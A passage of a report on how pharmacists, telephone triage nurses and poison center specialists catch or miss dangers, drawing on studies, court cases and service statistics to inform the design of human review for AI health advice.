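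The way a company organizes the work probably makes a large difference to how often its pharmacists fail. The pharmacists all had to qualify for a license, yet the failure rate at CVS was roughly twice that at Walgreens, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the failures. Pressure inside big chains can't be the whole explanation, because independent pharmacies had the highest failure rate.

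CVS, Walgreens and Walmart responded quickly, promising changes that would affect 22,000 drugstores and include more training for 123,000 pharmacists and technicians, CJR reports. Consumerist's *Pharmacists Will Hand Over Drug Combinations That Could Kill You* (2016) adds that CVS and Walmart would update their alert systems. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy urged states to require counseling for patients who pick up drugs that could be dangerous together, and the governor of Illinois proposed new rules on warnings.

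None of this shows that pharmacists now catch more interactions; only a repeat of the test could. The Picayune Item's *Don't rely on pharmacies to catch drug interactions, part 1* describes a similar test in 1996, when U.S. News & World Report sent reporters to pharmacies in seven cities and well over half of the pharmacies failed to warn them. The two tests used different cities and methods, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the failure rate was still above half twenty years later, even though pharmacies had come to rely far more on computers.

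### What makes counseling happen

The main US law on the pharmacist's check is the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 (OBRA '90). Its pharmacy rules, which took effect in 1993, cover patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Before dispensing to these patients, pharmacists must screen for problems such as interactions, allergies and wrong doses, and must offer to discuss the medicine. Most states have extended similar duties to other patients, and some require the discussion itself, not just the offer.

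Cohen and colleagues compared these rules in practice by having observers watch 2,733 customers pick up prescriptions at 45 pharmacies in and around four cities. In Boston and Philadelphia, where pharmacists only had to offer counseling, they counseled 2.2% and 4.2% of customers. In Minneapolis, where they had to counsel customers on new prescriptions, they counseled 16.4%. Phoenix had a similar requirement, but the state pharmacy board actively monitored compliance, and pharmacists counseled 61.0%. Four cities are too few to be conclusive, and some customers were collecting refills and may not have needed counseling. Still, the difference between Minneapolis and Phoenix suggests that monitoring matters at least as much as the wording of the rule.

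The way staff make the offer also has a large effect. When they asked customers whether they had any questions, 3% to 5% spoke to a pharmacist. When they said the pharmacist would like to speak with them, 84% to 94% did. Cohen and colleagues tried the second approach at 18 other pharmacies, for 11 high-risk products such as insulin and the blood thinner warfarin. Pharmacists there counseled 31 of 33 patients, compared with 16 of 54 in the pharmacies that carried on as usual. The groups were small and the researchers didn't assign pharmacies at random, but the difference is too large to dismiss. An app that ends with "Would you like to speak to a pharmacist?" is using the less effective approach.

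Counseling takes relatively little time. Conversations in the ordinary pharmacies averaged 1.3 minutes, and 519 of them turned up five errors or potential errors. That is a little over two hours of talking per error, and some of the errors might have been harmless. Pharmacists found four errors only because they opened the container and looked at the medicine with the patient, which they did in 2% of conversations at the ordinary pharmacies. They could probably catch many more errors by opening the container every time.

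Pharmacists often blame workload for what they miss. In a 2022 survey cited by the American Public Health Association, 82% said their growing list of duties was reducing patients' medication safety. They have an interest in saying so, but they are also best placed to know. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies* (El Hajj, Robinson-Barella and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, most of them qualitative, and identified management and money as one of five groups of causes, alongside the pharmacy's surroundings and its digital systems.

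The number of prescriptions is a poor measure of workload. In the pharmacies that Cohen and colleagues observed, counseling often got longer and better as weekly volume rose, up to about 6,000 prescriptions. Busier stores may have had more staff. A rule that limits how many AI cases a reviewer handles per hour should therefore also account for the reviewer's other work in that hour.

### When a pharmacist must refuse or warn

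A pharmacist may decline to fill a prescription that looks unsafe, and federal law sometimes requires her to refuse. A doctor may prescribe a controlled drug, such as an opioid, only for a legitimate medical purpose. A pharmacist who knowingly fills a prescription that lacks such a purpose also breaks the law, even if a licensed doctor signed it.

For other drugs, much depends on what the pharmacist knew. The leading Illinois case began in August 1993, when Heidi Happel's doctor prescribed the painkiller Toradol for severe cramps. She was allergic to aspirin, and people with that allergy shouldn't take Toradol. The doctor knew about the allergy but not the danger. Walmart's pharmacy had both facts. Its staff had asked Happel about allergies on each of about six earlier visits, and asked her husband when he came for the Toradol.

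The pharmacy manager testified that the pharmacist would have had to override the computer to fill the order. The pharmacist did not remember it. Happel was struggling to breathe within 40 minutes of her first dose. When she phoned the pharmacy, someone told her that the drug shouldn't be causing a problem. Emergency room doctors found that she was in anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction that can kill.

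In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), Walmart relied on the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this rule, a drug's maker need warn only the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the doctrine didn't protect the pharmacy in this case. A pharmacy that has a patient's allergy on file, and knows that the drug is unsafe with that allergy, must warn the patient or the doctor. The court thought the burden was tiny, since one phone call would have been enough. It sent the case back for a trial on whether Walmart had broken this duty and caused the injuries.

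Walmart also argued that such a duty would discourage pharmacies from asking about allergies, because a pharmacy that didn't know of any would have nothing to warn about. The court answered that customers who are asked naturally rely on the pharmacy to use the answer. Walmart's worry has some basis, though, because other rulings do give a lighter duty to pharmacists who know less. In *Morgan v. Wal-Mart* (2000), a Texas appeals court overturned a jury's verdict for the parents of a boy who had died after taking the antidepressant desipramine. The court held that pharmacists had no general duty to warn of side effects, and nobody had claimed that this pharmacy knew of a special danger to the boy.

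Illinois courts have kept the duty narrow as well. According to the National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn*, an appeals court later held that pharmacies need not judge whether a prescription's dose or duration is excessive. In December 2015, an appeals court applied the same idea to two pharmacies accused of causing a man's death by failing to warn him that his methadone prescription was excessive. HarrisMartin's *Pharmacies Not Liable for Failure to Warn Patient* (2016) reports that the pharmacies had access to his prescription history but no legal duty to monitor it. The courts reasoned that a dose too high for one patient may be right for another, and that only the doctor knows the patient well enough to tell.

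### Knowing more than the prescriber

A pharmacist's check adds most when the pharmacist knows something the prescriber didn't, such as a second doctor's prescription or an allergy that comes up at the counter, and has the power to stop the order because of it. When the deciding fact is a diagnosis or kidney test that isn't on the pharmacist's screen, the pharmacist can do little except phone and ask.

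Happel's case shows that meeting both conditions isn't enough. Her pharmacy had information her doctor lacked, and the computer should have halted the order, but she still got the drug. The pharmacies in the Tribune's test also had both prescriptions and, presumably, software to compare them. A pharmacist must still read the alert and have time to act on it.

Unlike the urgent care doctor, an AI system may already have the patient's full medication list and run the same interaction software as the pharmacy. In that case, a pharmacist who sees only the list will mostly repeat a comparison that software has already made twice. She can still notice an odd dose or a wrong patient, but she would add far more if she could see the latest blood tests or talk to the patient, who may mention that she stopped taking the drug in March because it made her dizzy.

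## What triage nurses catch and miss

Telephone triage nurses spend their whole shift on the kind of conversation that most pharmacists have with only a few customers. They can learn facts that aren't in any record, but only by questioning people they can't see. Researchers have tested how well nurses do this on thousands of real calls and hundreds of staged ones. The results look reassuring or alarming depending on which calls the researchers counted.

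### A call from start to finish

In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) tested Dutch call centers with a script in which a mother phones an after-hours line one evening. Her five-year-old son vomited a few minutes ago, and she asks whether to give him the paracetamol (acetaminophen) she has at home. She doesn't mention that he fell while playing that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head, because she hasn't connected the fall with the vomiting.

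The nurse starts with an open question, such as "What has been happening?", and asks for the boy's age and location. If the patient were older, she would also ask to speak to him directly, because relatives leave things out and she can learn something from his voice.

The nurse then asks red-flag questions, such as whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, to check for signs of immediate danger. If an answer is worrying, the nurse sends for an ambulance before doing the rest of the triage.

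If nothing alarming comes up, the nurse picks the protocol for the main complaint, and that choice determines what she asks next. For a vomiting child, the Dutch list had 15 required questions, including how often he had vomited, whether he was drinking, and whether he had a rash or had recently hurt his head.

The nurse uses the answers to decide whether the patient needs to see a doctor, and how soon. A child who is vomiting after a blow to the head should see a doctor that evening, while one who has vomited three times but is otherwise well can stay home.

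The nurse ends with home-care advice and *safety-net advice*, which tells the caller when to phone back, for example if the boy becomes hard to wake. If the nurse has made a mistake, this may be the last chance to correct it.

On most lines, software displays the questions, stores the answers and proposes a disposition. The nurse still has to notice when the mother sounds unsure and ask again in different words. The nurse can usually choose a more urgent disposition than the protocol's if she is worried. If she chooses a less urgent one, many services want a written reason or a second opinion.

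### Three safety figures for the same work

Huibers and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, pooled studies of nurses, doctors and other staff who answered calls when ordinary clinics were closed. They counted a call as unsafe if the staff member underestimated its urgency or sent the patient to too low a level of care. They got three very different results:

- Among all real callers, triage was safe in 97% of cases (ten studies, 4,934 patients).
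- Among real callers with highly urgent problems, it was safe in 89% (five studies, 1,266 patients).
- Among simulated patients with high-risk problems, it was safe in 46% (ten studies, with results from 9% to 100%).

The rarity of urgent problems can explain most of the gap between the first figure and the last. Suppose 1,000 people call and 50 of them have an urgent problem. If the nurses miss 27 of those 50 and handle everyone else safely, they have missed more than half of the urgent cases but handled 97% of all calls safely.

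That can't explain the gap between 89% and 46%, because both figures cover only urgent patients. One reason for the gap is that researchers write simulated cases to have a single right answer and count anything else as a mistake, while experts who review real calls often accept a range of decisions. Those experts may also be working from a written record. If nobody asked about the boy's fall, the record mentions only an upset stomach and the advice looks fine, so the 89% is probably too high. The 46% may be too low, since a simulated patient reveals certain facts only when asked, while a frightened parent might mention them unprompted.

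Either figure for urgent callers is more useful for designing a checkpoint than the 97%, which, like an agreement rate, mostly reflects easy cases rather than dangerous ones. The true share of urgent callers whom telephone staff handle safely probably lies between 46% and 89%, a wide range based on studies from 1989 to 2009. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017), a broader summary, cites a review in which between 44% and 98% of advice was appropriate, with a median of 75%.

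In Huibers and colleagues' review, 3% of all triage calls were unsafe. The review's discussion section gives 10% for all calls, but the data support that figure only for urgent callers. *Development and testing of the KERNset*, a paper on a tool for scoring calls, repeats the 10% claim.

Unsafe triage advice often does no harm, because many patients call back or go to a doctor anyway. But checkpoint designers shouldn't count on this, since the more patients trust the advice, the less likely they are to seek a second opinion.

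### What mystery patients found

In *Safety of telephone triage in general practitioner cooperatives*, Giesen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2007) had five trained callers phone triage nurses at four Dutch after-hours services, posing as patients with scripted illnesses. The nurses judged the urgency correctly in 69% of 352 contacts and underestimated it in 19%. Nurses with specific training in the national guidelines did better, but a background in hospital or primary care had no significant effect on how often nurses underestimated urgency.

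Derkx and colleagues ran a more revealing test, in which callers presented seven cases three times each to each of 17 Dutch centers, for 357 calls in all. Six of the cases formed three pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed in a single answer. In one pair, the vomiting boy had the same symptoms in both cases but had fallen in only one. The callers gave the deciding answer only if someone asked.

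On average, staff asked 21% of the required questions. They chose the right level of care in 58% of calls, but the right answer in four of the seven cases was to stay home, so telling every caller to stay home would have been right 57% of the time.

In the pair of cases about the boy, staff gave the right advice in 96% of calls when he hadn't fallen and in 2% when he had. In the three cases where the patient needed to come in that evening, staff gave that advice in 17 of 153 calls, and the researchers could find no clinical reason for it in seven of those 17.

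These results are limited because none of the cases was a true emergency, and Derkx and colleagues note that call handlers respond well to very urgent calls. The paper also describes the handlers as non-clinicians, although other Dutch research calls people in this job triage nurses. The calls also took place around twenty years ago. Dutch triage nurses now use a national triage tool and work under a doctor's supervision.

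Giesen and colleagues had recommended that a specially trained doctor check every case a second time, and Dutch services introduced physicians who approve all telephone decisions. Huibers and colleagues suggest that this may explain the fairly low rate of safety incidents in a later Dutch study, which found them in 2.4% of contacts. A third of those incidents were related to telephone triage. But the study relied on medical records, so it could not detect failures to ask a necessary question.

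Derkx and colleagues also recorded six calls in which a doctor phoned back a caller with a fever who had mentioned taking antimalarial tablets. The patient had been taking them irregularly and needed to be seen that evening, but the doctors told four of the six callers to look after themselves at home. Six calls are too few to prove much, but they show that a doctor can misjudge a case even after hearing the deciding clue and speaking to the patient.

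### Nurses and doctors compared

Two Danish regions run their after-hours medical phone lines differently, which creates a natural experiment. In one, general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) answer calls without decision software. In the other, nurses who must use such software take most calls, and physicians from various specialties the rest. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, had 24 physicians listen to 1,294 randomly chosen recordings, with beeps covering anything that revealed who was speaking.

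| Who took the call | Undertriaged | Overtriaged | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs | 7.3% | 4.3% | 2 min 57 s |
| Nurses with software | 3.7% | 9.1% | 4 min 44 s |
| Physicians of various specialties | 6.1% | 8.2% | 4 min 1 s |

Per 1,000 calls, the nurses undertriaged 36 fewer patients than the GPs and overtriaged 48 more. They were also better at asking the essential questions, covering the patient's medical history, and asking to speak to the patient. The extra two minutes they spent per call probably contributed to this.

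The study can't show whether the better results came from the nurses, the software or the way the services are organized. The GPs were paid per service and the nurses by the hour, so the GPs had a reason to be quick. The physicians on the panel tended to favor calls by their own profession, and the panel included no nurses, so this bias probably worked against the nurses.

A second study, *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, by Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, looked at 405 calls about abdominal pain in people aged 30 and over. The causes of such pain range from indigestion to a tearing aorta. Nurses again undertriaged about half as often as GPs, but they overtriaged about four times as often. Staff undertriaged 13.2% of these callers at night, compared with 6.4% during the day and evening. Night staff may have been tired, or they may have been stricter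 because appointments were scarce.

Staff also undertriaged 11.3% of callers aged 60 and over, compared with 6.3% of younger ones. That difference could be due to chance, although earlier studies found the same pattern. It still deserves attention because older callers are more likely to be seriously ill.

A product that advertises "doctor-reviewed" triage is not necessarily safer than one that relies on nurses, because a nurse with five minutes and a list of questions may well do better than a doctor with three minutes and no list.

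### Working conditions behind unsafe calls

Newer reviews have tried to explain why calls go wrong, but the evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. *A systematic review and 'best-fit' framework synthesis of contributory factors* (Poots, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) collected 96 studies. Twenty-nine never defined safety, and only five used data from actual harmful events. Most looked at the individual caller or staff member, and very few examined factors such as room noise.

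Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues (2024), in *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres*, reviewed 62 studies and found that organizational conditions affect triage calls. When the queue grows, staff talk faster and more mechanically, and base decisions on less information. Long shifts and night shifts make conversations worse, and shortages of doctors and ambulances affect what staff decide. New staff can focus so much on the computer that they neglect their own medical knowledge. Most of these findings come from interviews, which are good evidence of what staff and callers notice but can't show how many errors each factor causes.

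The software has mixed effects. Nurses told researchers that it structures the conversation and reminds them of important questions when their own experience is not enough. Callers also accept advice more readily when they hear that it came from the system. This helps when the system is right, but it also makes callers more likely to believe wrong advice, because a nurse delivers it and a computer appears to support it.

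### England's two-step line

England's national urgent care line, NHS 111, resembles a common design for AI products. Callers first speak to a handler with no clinical training, who uses a program called NHS Pathways that determines which questions to ask and what care to recommend. Many callers then speak to a clinician, usually a nurse. The line received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, and clinicians assessed 45% of the calls that went through triage, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026).

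Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* that handlers follow the program and ask for help with complex cases, while clinicians may depart from it when their own judgment differs.

Clinicians often change the urgency that call handlers assign. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery*, studied 98,946 calls that handlers had passed on for urgent care. The clinicians, who had their own decision software, lowered the urgency of 74% and raised it for 12%. Among patients whom handlers had rated as able to wait up to a day, clinicians decided that 9% needed care within two hours or an emergency response.

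In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) linked the same calls to hospital records from the 24 hours after each call to see whether changing a decision had improved it.

| | Handler with software | Clinician's re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients rated as needing care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Share of those patients who went to an emergency department | 21% | 46% |
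| Patients rated as able to wait more than six hours, whom emergency staff then judged very urgent or in need of resuscitation | 159 | 493 |

The clinicians removed about 50,000 urgent ratings, which spared many people a rushed trip and freed doctors to see others. They also roughly tripled the number of very sick patients whose rating let them wait, to 493. That was about 16% of all the patients whom emergency staff put in the top two categories.

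Some patients may have become worse after the call. But the comparison also favors the clinicians, because they spoke to the patient last and people tend to follow the latest advice they get. Sexton and colleagues conclude that clinicians triage more accurately, which is right if accuracy means picking out the people who will need a hospital without alarming everybody else. However, the service caught fewer sick patients with the second step than without it.

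Clinician triage looks better in the children's calls that Lewis and colleagues studied. Clinicians recommended staying home in 31% of their calls, compared with 0.9% for handlers working alone. Among children whose parents took them to an emergency department despite this advice, those advised by a clinician were not significantly more likely to be admitted than those advised by a handler. The comparison covers 972,221 calls, but clinicians and handlers didn't get the same mix of patients, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that.

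The result of a re-check depends heavily on who does it. All the clinicians in the 2023 study used the same program, but the middle half of them ranged from rating 38% of their calls urgent to rating 70% urgent. In the 2025 study, likely undertriage also varied by clinician, and it depended more on the clinician than on anything about the patient. It was more common after midnight, as in Denmark, and in calls under five minutes.

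### Re-checking ambulances and emergency visits

Both studies by Sexton and colleagues leave out the callers whom handlers sent straight to an ambulance or an emergency department. In June 2026, 11.5% of triaged calls went to the ambulance service and 15.0% to an emergency treatment center, according to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026).

There is less evidence on re-checking these dispositions. Pulse's *Three-quarters of NHS 111 referrals to A&E are unnecessary* reports that GPs reviewed 1,474 cases that handlers had sent to emergency departments and would have sent only 400 themselves. They would have sent about 45% of the cases to an after-hours clinic or minor injuries unit, and told 28% to manage at home or use a non-urgent service. The headline overstates this finding, because the review shows how often GPs disagreed with handlers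 but doesn't establish how many of the other 1,074 patients would have been safe without going to an emergency department.

In a related scheme for 999, England's emergency number, clinicians phone some callers in "category 2", the second most urgent group, to check whether they need an ambulance. NHS England told HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, that ambulance journeys fell by 4% in a pilot with no adverse incidents. In three regions, the ambulance leaves as soon as one is free, even if the clinician hasn't finished. In the West Midlands, the service holds some ambulances back for up to 23 minutes to allow time for the check.

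Sending an ambulance before the nurse reviews the case leads to some unnecessary trips, but a slow review does the patient no harm. If the ambulance has to wait for the review, a slow nurse delays help for someone who may be having a stroke. When an AI service has already recommended an ambulance, the nurse should call while it is on its way.

### The nurse's legal duties

US law generally holds a triage nurse to the standard of a reasonably careful nurse with similar training in the same situation. This standard also applies by phone, but because the nurse can't examine the patient, she should ask more questions and send the patient to be examined in person when she is unsure. A bad outcome doesn't prove negligence, because the patient must show that the nurse fell short of the standard and that this caused the harm.

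Each state's nursing law sets a triage nurse's scope of practice. An ordinary registered nurse may assess symptoms, decide how urgent they are and give advice, but may not make a medical diagnosis or prescribe. Protocols approved by a physician typically cover advice about medicines, such as a child's dose of acetaminophen. The nurse normally also needs a license valid where the caller is. An agreement between most states makes this easier, but a company offering nurse review nationwide still has to match nurses to patients by location.

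A protocol is evidence, though rarely conclusive, of what a careful nurse would do. A nurse who sends someone to more urgent care than the protocol recommends seldom has much to explain. If she chooses less urgent care, she needs a good reason, and her employer's rules may require a doctor's approval. Following the protocol isn't a complete defense. If a mother says her son is getting hard to wake, the nurse can't carry on with routine questions about vomiting just because they come next on the screen.

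A triage nurse's notes should show which protocol she used, what she asked, what the caller answered, what she advised and whether the caller agreed to follow it. Negative answers matter as much as positive ones, because if she doesn't write down "no head injury", she has to rely on a recording or on her memory of one call among thousands to show that she asked.

Employers are usually liable for their nurses' negligence, and can also be liable for their own failures, such as poor training, unsafe protocols or too few staff. An untrained handler has no nursing license to lose and little freedom to depart from the script, so more of the responsibility should fall on whoever wrote the script and put the handler on the phone.

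Malpractice claims seem to be rare. Poots and colleagues cite a study that counted at least 33 claims against Sweden's national nurse line in the dozen years after it opened in 2003. The low count is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who gets worse at home may never learn that the nurse should have asked another question.

### Why a transcript is not enough

If nobody asks the mother about a fall, the transcript of her call could be identical to one about a boy who never fell and only needs rest, even though her child needs a doctor tonight. A careful reviewer might notice that the question is missing, but she can't supply the answer. The English clinicians could ask it themselves because they normally phone the patient back.

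So a nurse adds most while the conversation is still going on, or when she can reopen it. Nurses don't always ask better questions than software. The Dutch handlers skipped four out of five required questions, while a program can easily ask every caller every question on a fixed list, at any hour. People are more useful for following up an answer that doesn't quite fit, as when the mother says her son has a slight headache and a good nurse asks what he was doing that afternoon.

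A service that wants this benefit has to pay for nurses' time on the phone with patients. The Danish nurses' calls averaged just under five minutes. At that rate, one nurse could phone about 12 patients an hour if she did nothing else, and far fewer if she also read each case and wrote notes.

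## What poison centers catch and miss

Poison center specialists question callers much as triage nurses do, but their decisions more often depend on a calculation. Many substances have a limit, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, below which a patient can safely stay home. Software can do this calculation, and since the end of 2014 an automated tool called webPOISONCONTROL has done it for the public. A person gives advice only when a case falls outside set limits. Poison control therefore offers an unusually long record of what happens when experts advise on only some cases.

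### A toddler and an open bottle

Suppose a father finds his two-year-old daughter holding an open bottle of children's acetaminophen (Tylenol). He calls the national Poison Help line, which connects him to one of 53 accredited regional centers.

*Acetaminophen Poisoning* (Dart, Erdman and colleagues, 2006) lists what the specialist must find out: the patient's age, whether the overdose was deliberate, the exact product and dose, whether the patient took it all at once, and what other medicines might be involved. The specialist also needs the patient's weight, the time of the overdose and any symptoms. Anyone who may have meant to harm themselves goes straight to an emergency department whatever the dose, as does anyone with signs of poisoning such as repeated vomiting or confusion.

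Otherwise, the decision depends on the dose. *Out-of-hospital assessment and triage of paracetamol (acetaminophen) exposure*, the 2025 guideline for the US and Canada by Fox, Dalton and colleagues, recommends sending patients to an emergency department if they took at least 200 mg per kilogram or 10 grams, whichever is less, within 24 hours. The girl weighs 12 kg, so her threshold for referral is 2,400 mg. Children's liquid acetaminophen typically contains 160 mg per 5 ml, and this bottle holds 120 ml. A careful specialist assumes she drank everything missing from the bottle.

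| What the father says about the bottle, now empty | Largest possible dose | Dose per kilogram | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was half full | 1,920 mg | 160 mg | Stay home |
| It was full | 3,840 mg | 320 mg | Emergency department |
| He doesn't know | Up to 3,840 mg | Unknown | Emergency department |

The division takes seconds, but one wrong fact can reverse the advice. If the father gives his daughter's weight as 26, meaning pounds, and the specialist enters 26 kg, the specialist will calculate a dose of 148 mg per kilogram for the full bottle and advise keeping the girl home. A reviewer could catch this if the screen showed her age next to her weight, because a two-year-old who weighs 26 kg would be extremely heavy.

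The specialist also has to ask about the past few days, because a father worried about the open bottle may not think to mention the medicine he has been giving his daughter. If the girl has had a fever and her parents have been giving her too much medicine, the limit falls to 150 mg per kilogram a day over two days, and to 100 mg per kilogram a day beyond that. Dart and colleagues found that nearly all the published acetaminophen deaths in children under six involved repeated overdoses.

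If the girl can stay home, the specialist tells her father which symptoms to watch for and may phone later to check on her. If she needs a hospital, the specialist alerts the staff there. The key blood test is done four hours after the overdose, and the antidote works best within about eight hours, so there is time for a proper conversation. *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments*, a RAND report by Metz, Marsolais and colleagues (2026), reports that the first call about an exposure lasted 10.8 minutes on average at seven surveyed centers, more than twice as long as the Danish nurses' triage calls.

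A medical toxicologist is on call at any hour for hard cases. Hospital doctors also phone for help, as they did in the bromide case. About 30% of the cases centers handled in 2023 came from hospitals and health professionals.

### When centers use different limits

A written limit helps only if people agree on it. Before the 2006 guideline, US centers' limits for acetaminophen ranged from 120 to 201 mg per kilogram. A girl who had swallowed 160 mg per kilogram would have gone to the hospital in one region and stayed home in another.

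*webPOISONCONTROL* (Litovitz, Benson and Smolinske, 2016) reports that national guidelines published between 2003 and 2008 covered only 107 ingredients. For other substances, centers used their own rules or assessed the danger anew each time, so advice varied between centers and even within them. Litovitz and colleagues, whose own center runs the automated tool, treat this variation as a fault. *Tele-triaging*, an interview study of pharmacists at an Australian poison center, describes the specialists' flexible judgment as a strength because it lets them fit the advice to the case.

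Flexibility is valuable when a case is unusual, such as when a parent keeps changing the story, but it doesn't justify giving different advice to two healthy toddlers who swallowed the same dose. A service could reasonably have software calculate the dose and apply the limit, and let the specialist override the result for a stated reason.

### Most callers stay home

US poison centers handled 2,092,689 human exposures in 2024, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*. In 66.6% of them, the person stayed where the exposure happened and had no medical treatment. In 1.8%, the person died or had an effect that was life-threatening or left lasting disability.

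America's Poison Centers, which accredits the centers, commissioned the nonprofit research organization RAND to estimate their economic benefit. In the resulting study, Metz and colleagues estimated a benefit of about $3.1 billion a year, or $16.77 for every dollar spent. Under other assumptions, the return ranged from $13 to $29 per dollar.

About half of the total comes from avoided medical care, and that part depends heavily on guesses. RAND averaged nine studies, most of which asked callers what they would have done without a poison center. On average, 45% would have gone to an emergency department, but the results ranged from 22% to 70%. *A Survey of Primary Care Offices* (Austin, Brooks and colleagues, 2012) asked 100 doctors' offices a similar question and found that they would have sent 82.5% of such calls to 911 or an emergency department. The exact saving is uncertain, but without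 specialist advice many people would clearly go to a hospital unnecessarily. The average case costs a center $85, while RAND estimates that an emergency visit for poisoning costs $1,336.

Avoided visits are much weaker evidence that specialists catch the dangerous cases. A center that told every caller to stay home would avoid even more visits. Judging an AI service by how many emergency visits it prevents has the same problem.

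### How well specialists predict serious harm

*Specialist discrimination of toxic exposure severity at a poison control center* (2009) comes closer to measuring how well specialists recognize danger. In 22,576 cases at one regional center, specialists predicted during the first call how severe the case would be, then recorded the actual outcome when they closed it.

Its main result is a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means, roughly, that given two random cases of different severity, the specialist would have rated the more severe one higher 94% of the time. But specialists recognized only 62% of the cases that turned out to have a major effect, and they missed 32% of the cases with a moderate, major or fatal effect.

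Both results can be true because most cases are mild and easy to rank. The triage nurses showed the same pattern, handling 97% of all calls safely but doing much worse with urgent ones. Among 1,000 cases at the 2024 national rate, about 18 would end in a major effect or death. Specialists who recognized 62% of those would miss about seven.

A specialist can mispredict the outcome and still give good advice, for example by expecting a mild illness but sending the patient to a hospital to be safe. Some patients also get worse in ways nobody could have foreseen during the first call. But the study left out cases that nobody followed up, and the specialists graded the outcomes of their own predictions, so the results may overstate their accuracy.

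Callbacks exist partly because first impressions can be wrong, but they don't reach everyone. Litovitz and colleagues report that in early 2015, US centers followed up only 30% of cases in which someone accidentally swallowed a single substance and stayed home. Centers seem to save most of their callbacks for patients they already consider at risk. That is a sensible use of time, but it does little to protect a patient whose risk the specialist has underestimated.

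### Little public evidence on wrong advice

There is little data on poison centers' errors. The Institute of Medicine's *Forging a Poison Prevention and Control System* (2004) found little data on how well centers handled cases, and essentially none on whether they reduced illness or death. Deaths are rare and poisonings vary widely, so a study would need a very large number of cases to detect a difference. Dart and colleagues noted that no published experiment had tested the centers' standard process of taking a history, estimating the dose and deciding on a referral.

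Poison centers check their own work. To be certified in 2004, a center had to run a quality program that focused on high-risk, common or problem-prone cases. Centers also reviewed records and listened to calls. These audits can correct a specialist's habits, but the public can't learn from them how often specialists give wrong advice unless someone publishes the results. The 2024 national statistics sort cases by age, substance and severity but don't include a count of mistakes.

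Researchers have occasionally tested specialists with staged cases, and the Institute of Medicine suggested that centers might use this method for routine quality control, which would be a good idea. A caller could mention the missing syrup and reveal the two days of fever medicine only if asked, as the Dutch mystery callers did with the boy's fall. Without such tests, poison centers can't serve as proof that experts rarely make mistakes on the phone.

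### Certification, supervision and liability

Specialists train for three months to a year before they answer calls alone, according to the Institute of Medicine. Under the rules it described, a nurse, pharmacist or physician had to complete 2,000 hours of experience, handle 2,000 calls and then pass an exam to become certified. Staff with less medical training could also take calls, but only with a certified specialist or a director on site. The medical director of each certified center had to be a medical toxicologist.

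The Institute of Medicine was uneasy that one association both represented poison centers and certified them and their staff, and thought an independent body might be better. The association, America's Poison Centers, still accredits the centers and runs the specialists' exam, according to Metz and colleagues. A company that wrote its own qualifying exam for the people who review its AI's advice would have an even stronger reason to make the exam easy.

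Courts generally judge a specialist's advice, like a triage nurse's, by what a careful colleague would have done. A published limit has the same role as the nurse's protocol, and the 2006 guideline itself allows decisions that differ from its recommendations.

State law can change who pays damages. Many states limit lawsuits against public bodies, which may protect a center run by a state university or health department, and a legislature can grant immunity for advice given in good faith. These protections vary by state, and it is harder to tell which apply because 18 states and territories rely on a center in another state. A private AI company that hires poison specialists shouldn't assume they will keep any legal protection they had at a public center.

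### What webPOISONCONTROL does alone

The National Capital Poison Center built webPOISONCONTROL for people who can't or won't phone. The center says the tool has now handled 1.2 million exposures and handles more than 150,000 a year.

webPOISONCONTROL first screens out some users. The original version accepted only patients between six months and 79 years old who had swallowed a single substance, had no symptoms or serious illness, and were not pregnant or suicidal. The tool now accepts some symptoms and other kinds of contact, such as a splash in the eye. According to National Capital Poison Center's *About webPOISONCONTROL data*, it still excludes deliberate overdoses, pregnancy and mixtures of substances, and tells those users to call a poison center.

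For everyone else, the tool asks for the product, amount, age, time and, if needed, weight, then applies a rule that toxicologists wrote for that ingredient. It tells the user to stay home, call a poison center, or go to an emergency department. Users told to stay home also get a list of symptoms that would mean the patient needs more help. The tool later emails to ask how the patient is doing and can change its advice based on the reply.

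Two features make the design more cautious. The tool's limits for the public are often lower than those it gives specialists at poison centers, so it recommends a call for a borderline dose that a specialist might manage at home. Toxicologists also review the cases the next day, on a scale that few services attempt.

Litovitz and colleagues report that toxicologists checked all 9,256 cases from the pilot and found every calculation correct. The review tested only whether the software had applied its rule properly to the numbers that users typed. If a mother entered 30 ml when her son had drunk 90 ml, the toxicologist would see a correct calculation.

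Some users clearly weren't sure what to enter. Nearly 8% submitted the case again with a slightly different dose or made another small change. A specialist who heard a father say "maybe half the bottle, maybe more" would use the larger amount, but the software treated each attempt as a separate case.

### Outcomes that nobody reported

In the pilot, the tool told 73.3% of users to stay home, 24.5% to call a center and 2.1% to go to an emergency department. Of the users told to stay home, none reported a life-threatening effect or a death, but two were hospitalized: an eight-year-old with a racing heart after taking an attention-deficit drug, and an adult with high blood pressure after taking thyroid medicine.

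These results come from the 31.2% of home cases with any follow-up, about 2,100 people. Even if they were typical of the rest, finding no major effects among them doesn't rule out a true rate of about one major effect in 700 cases. They may not have been typical, since a parent at a child's hospital bedside may not answer an automated email.

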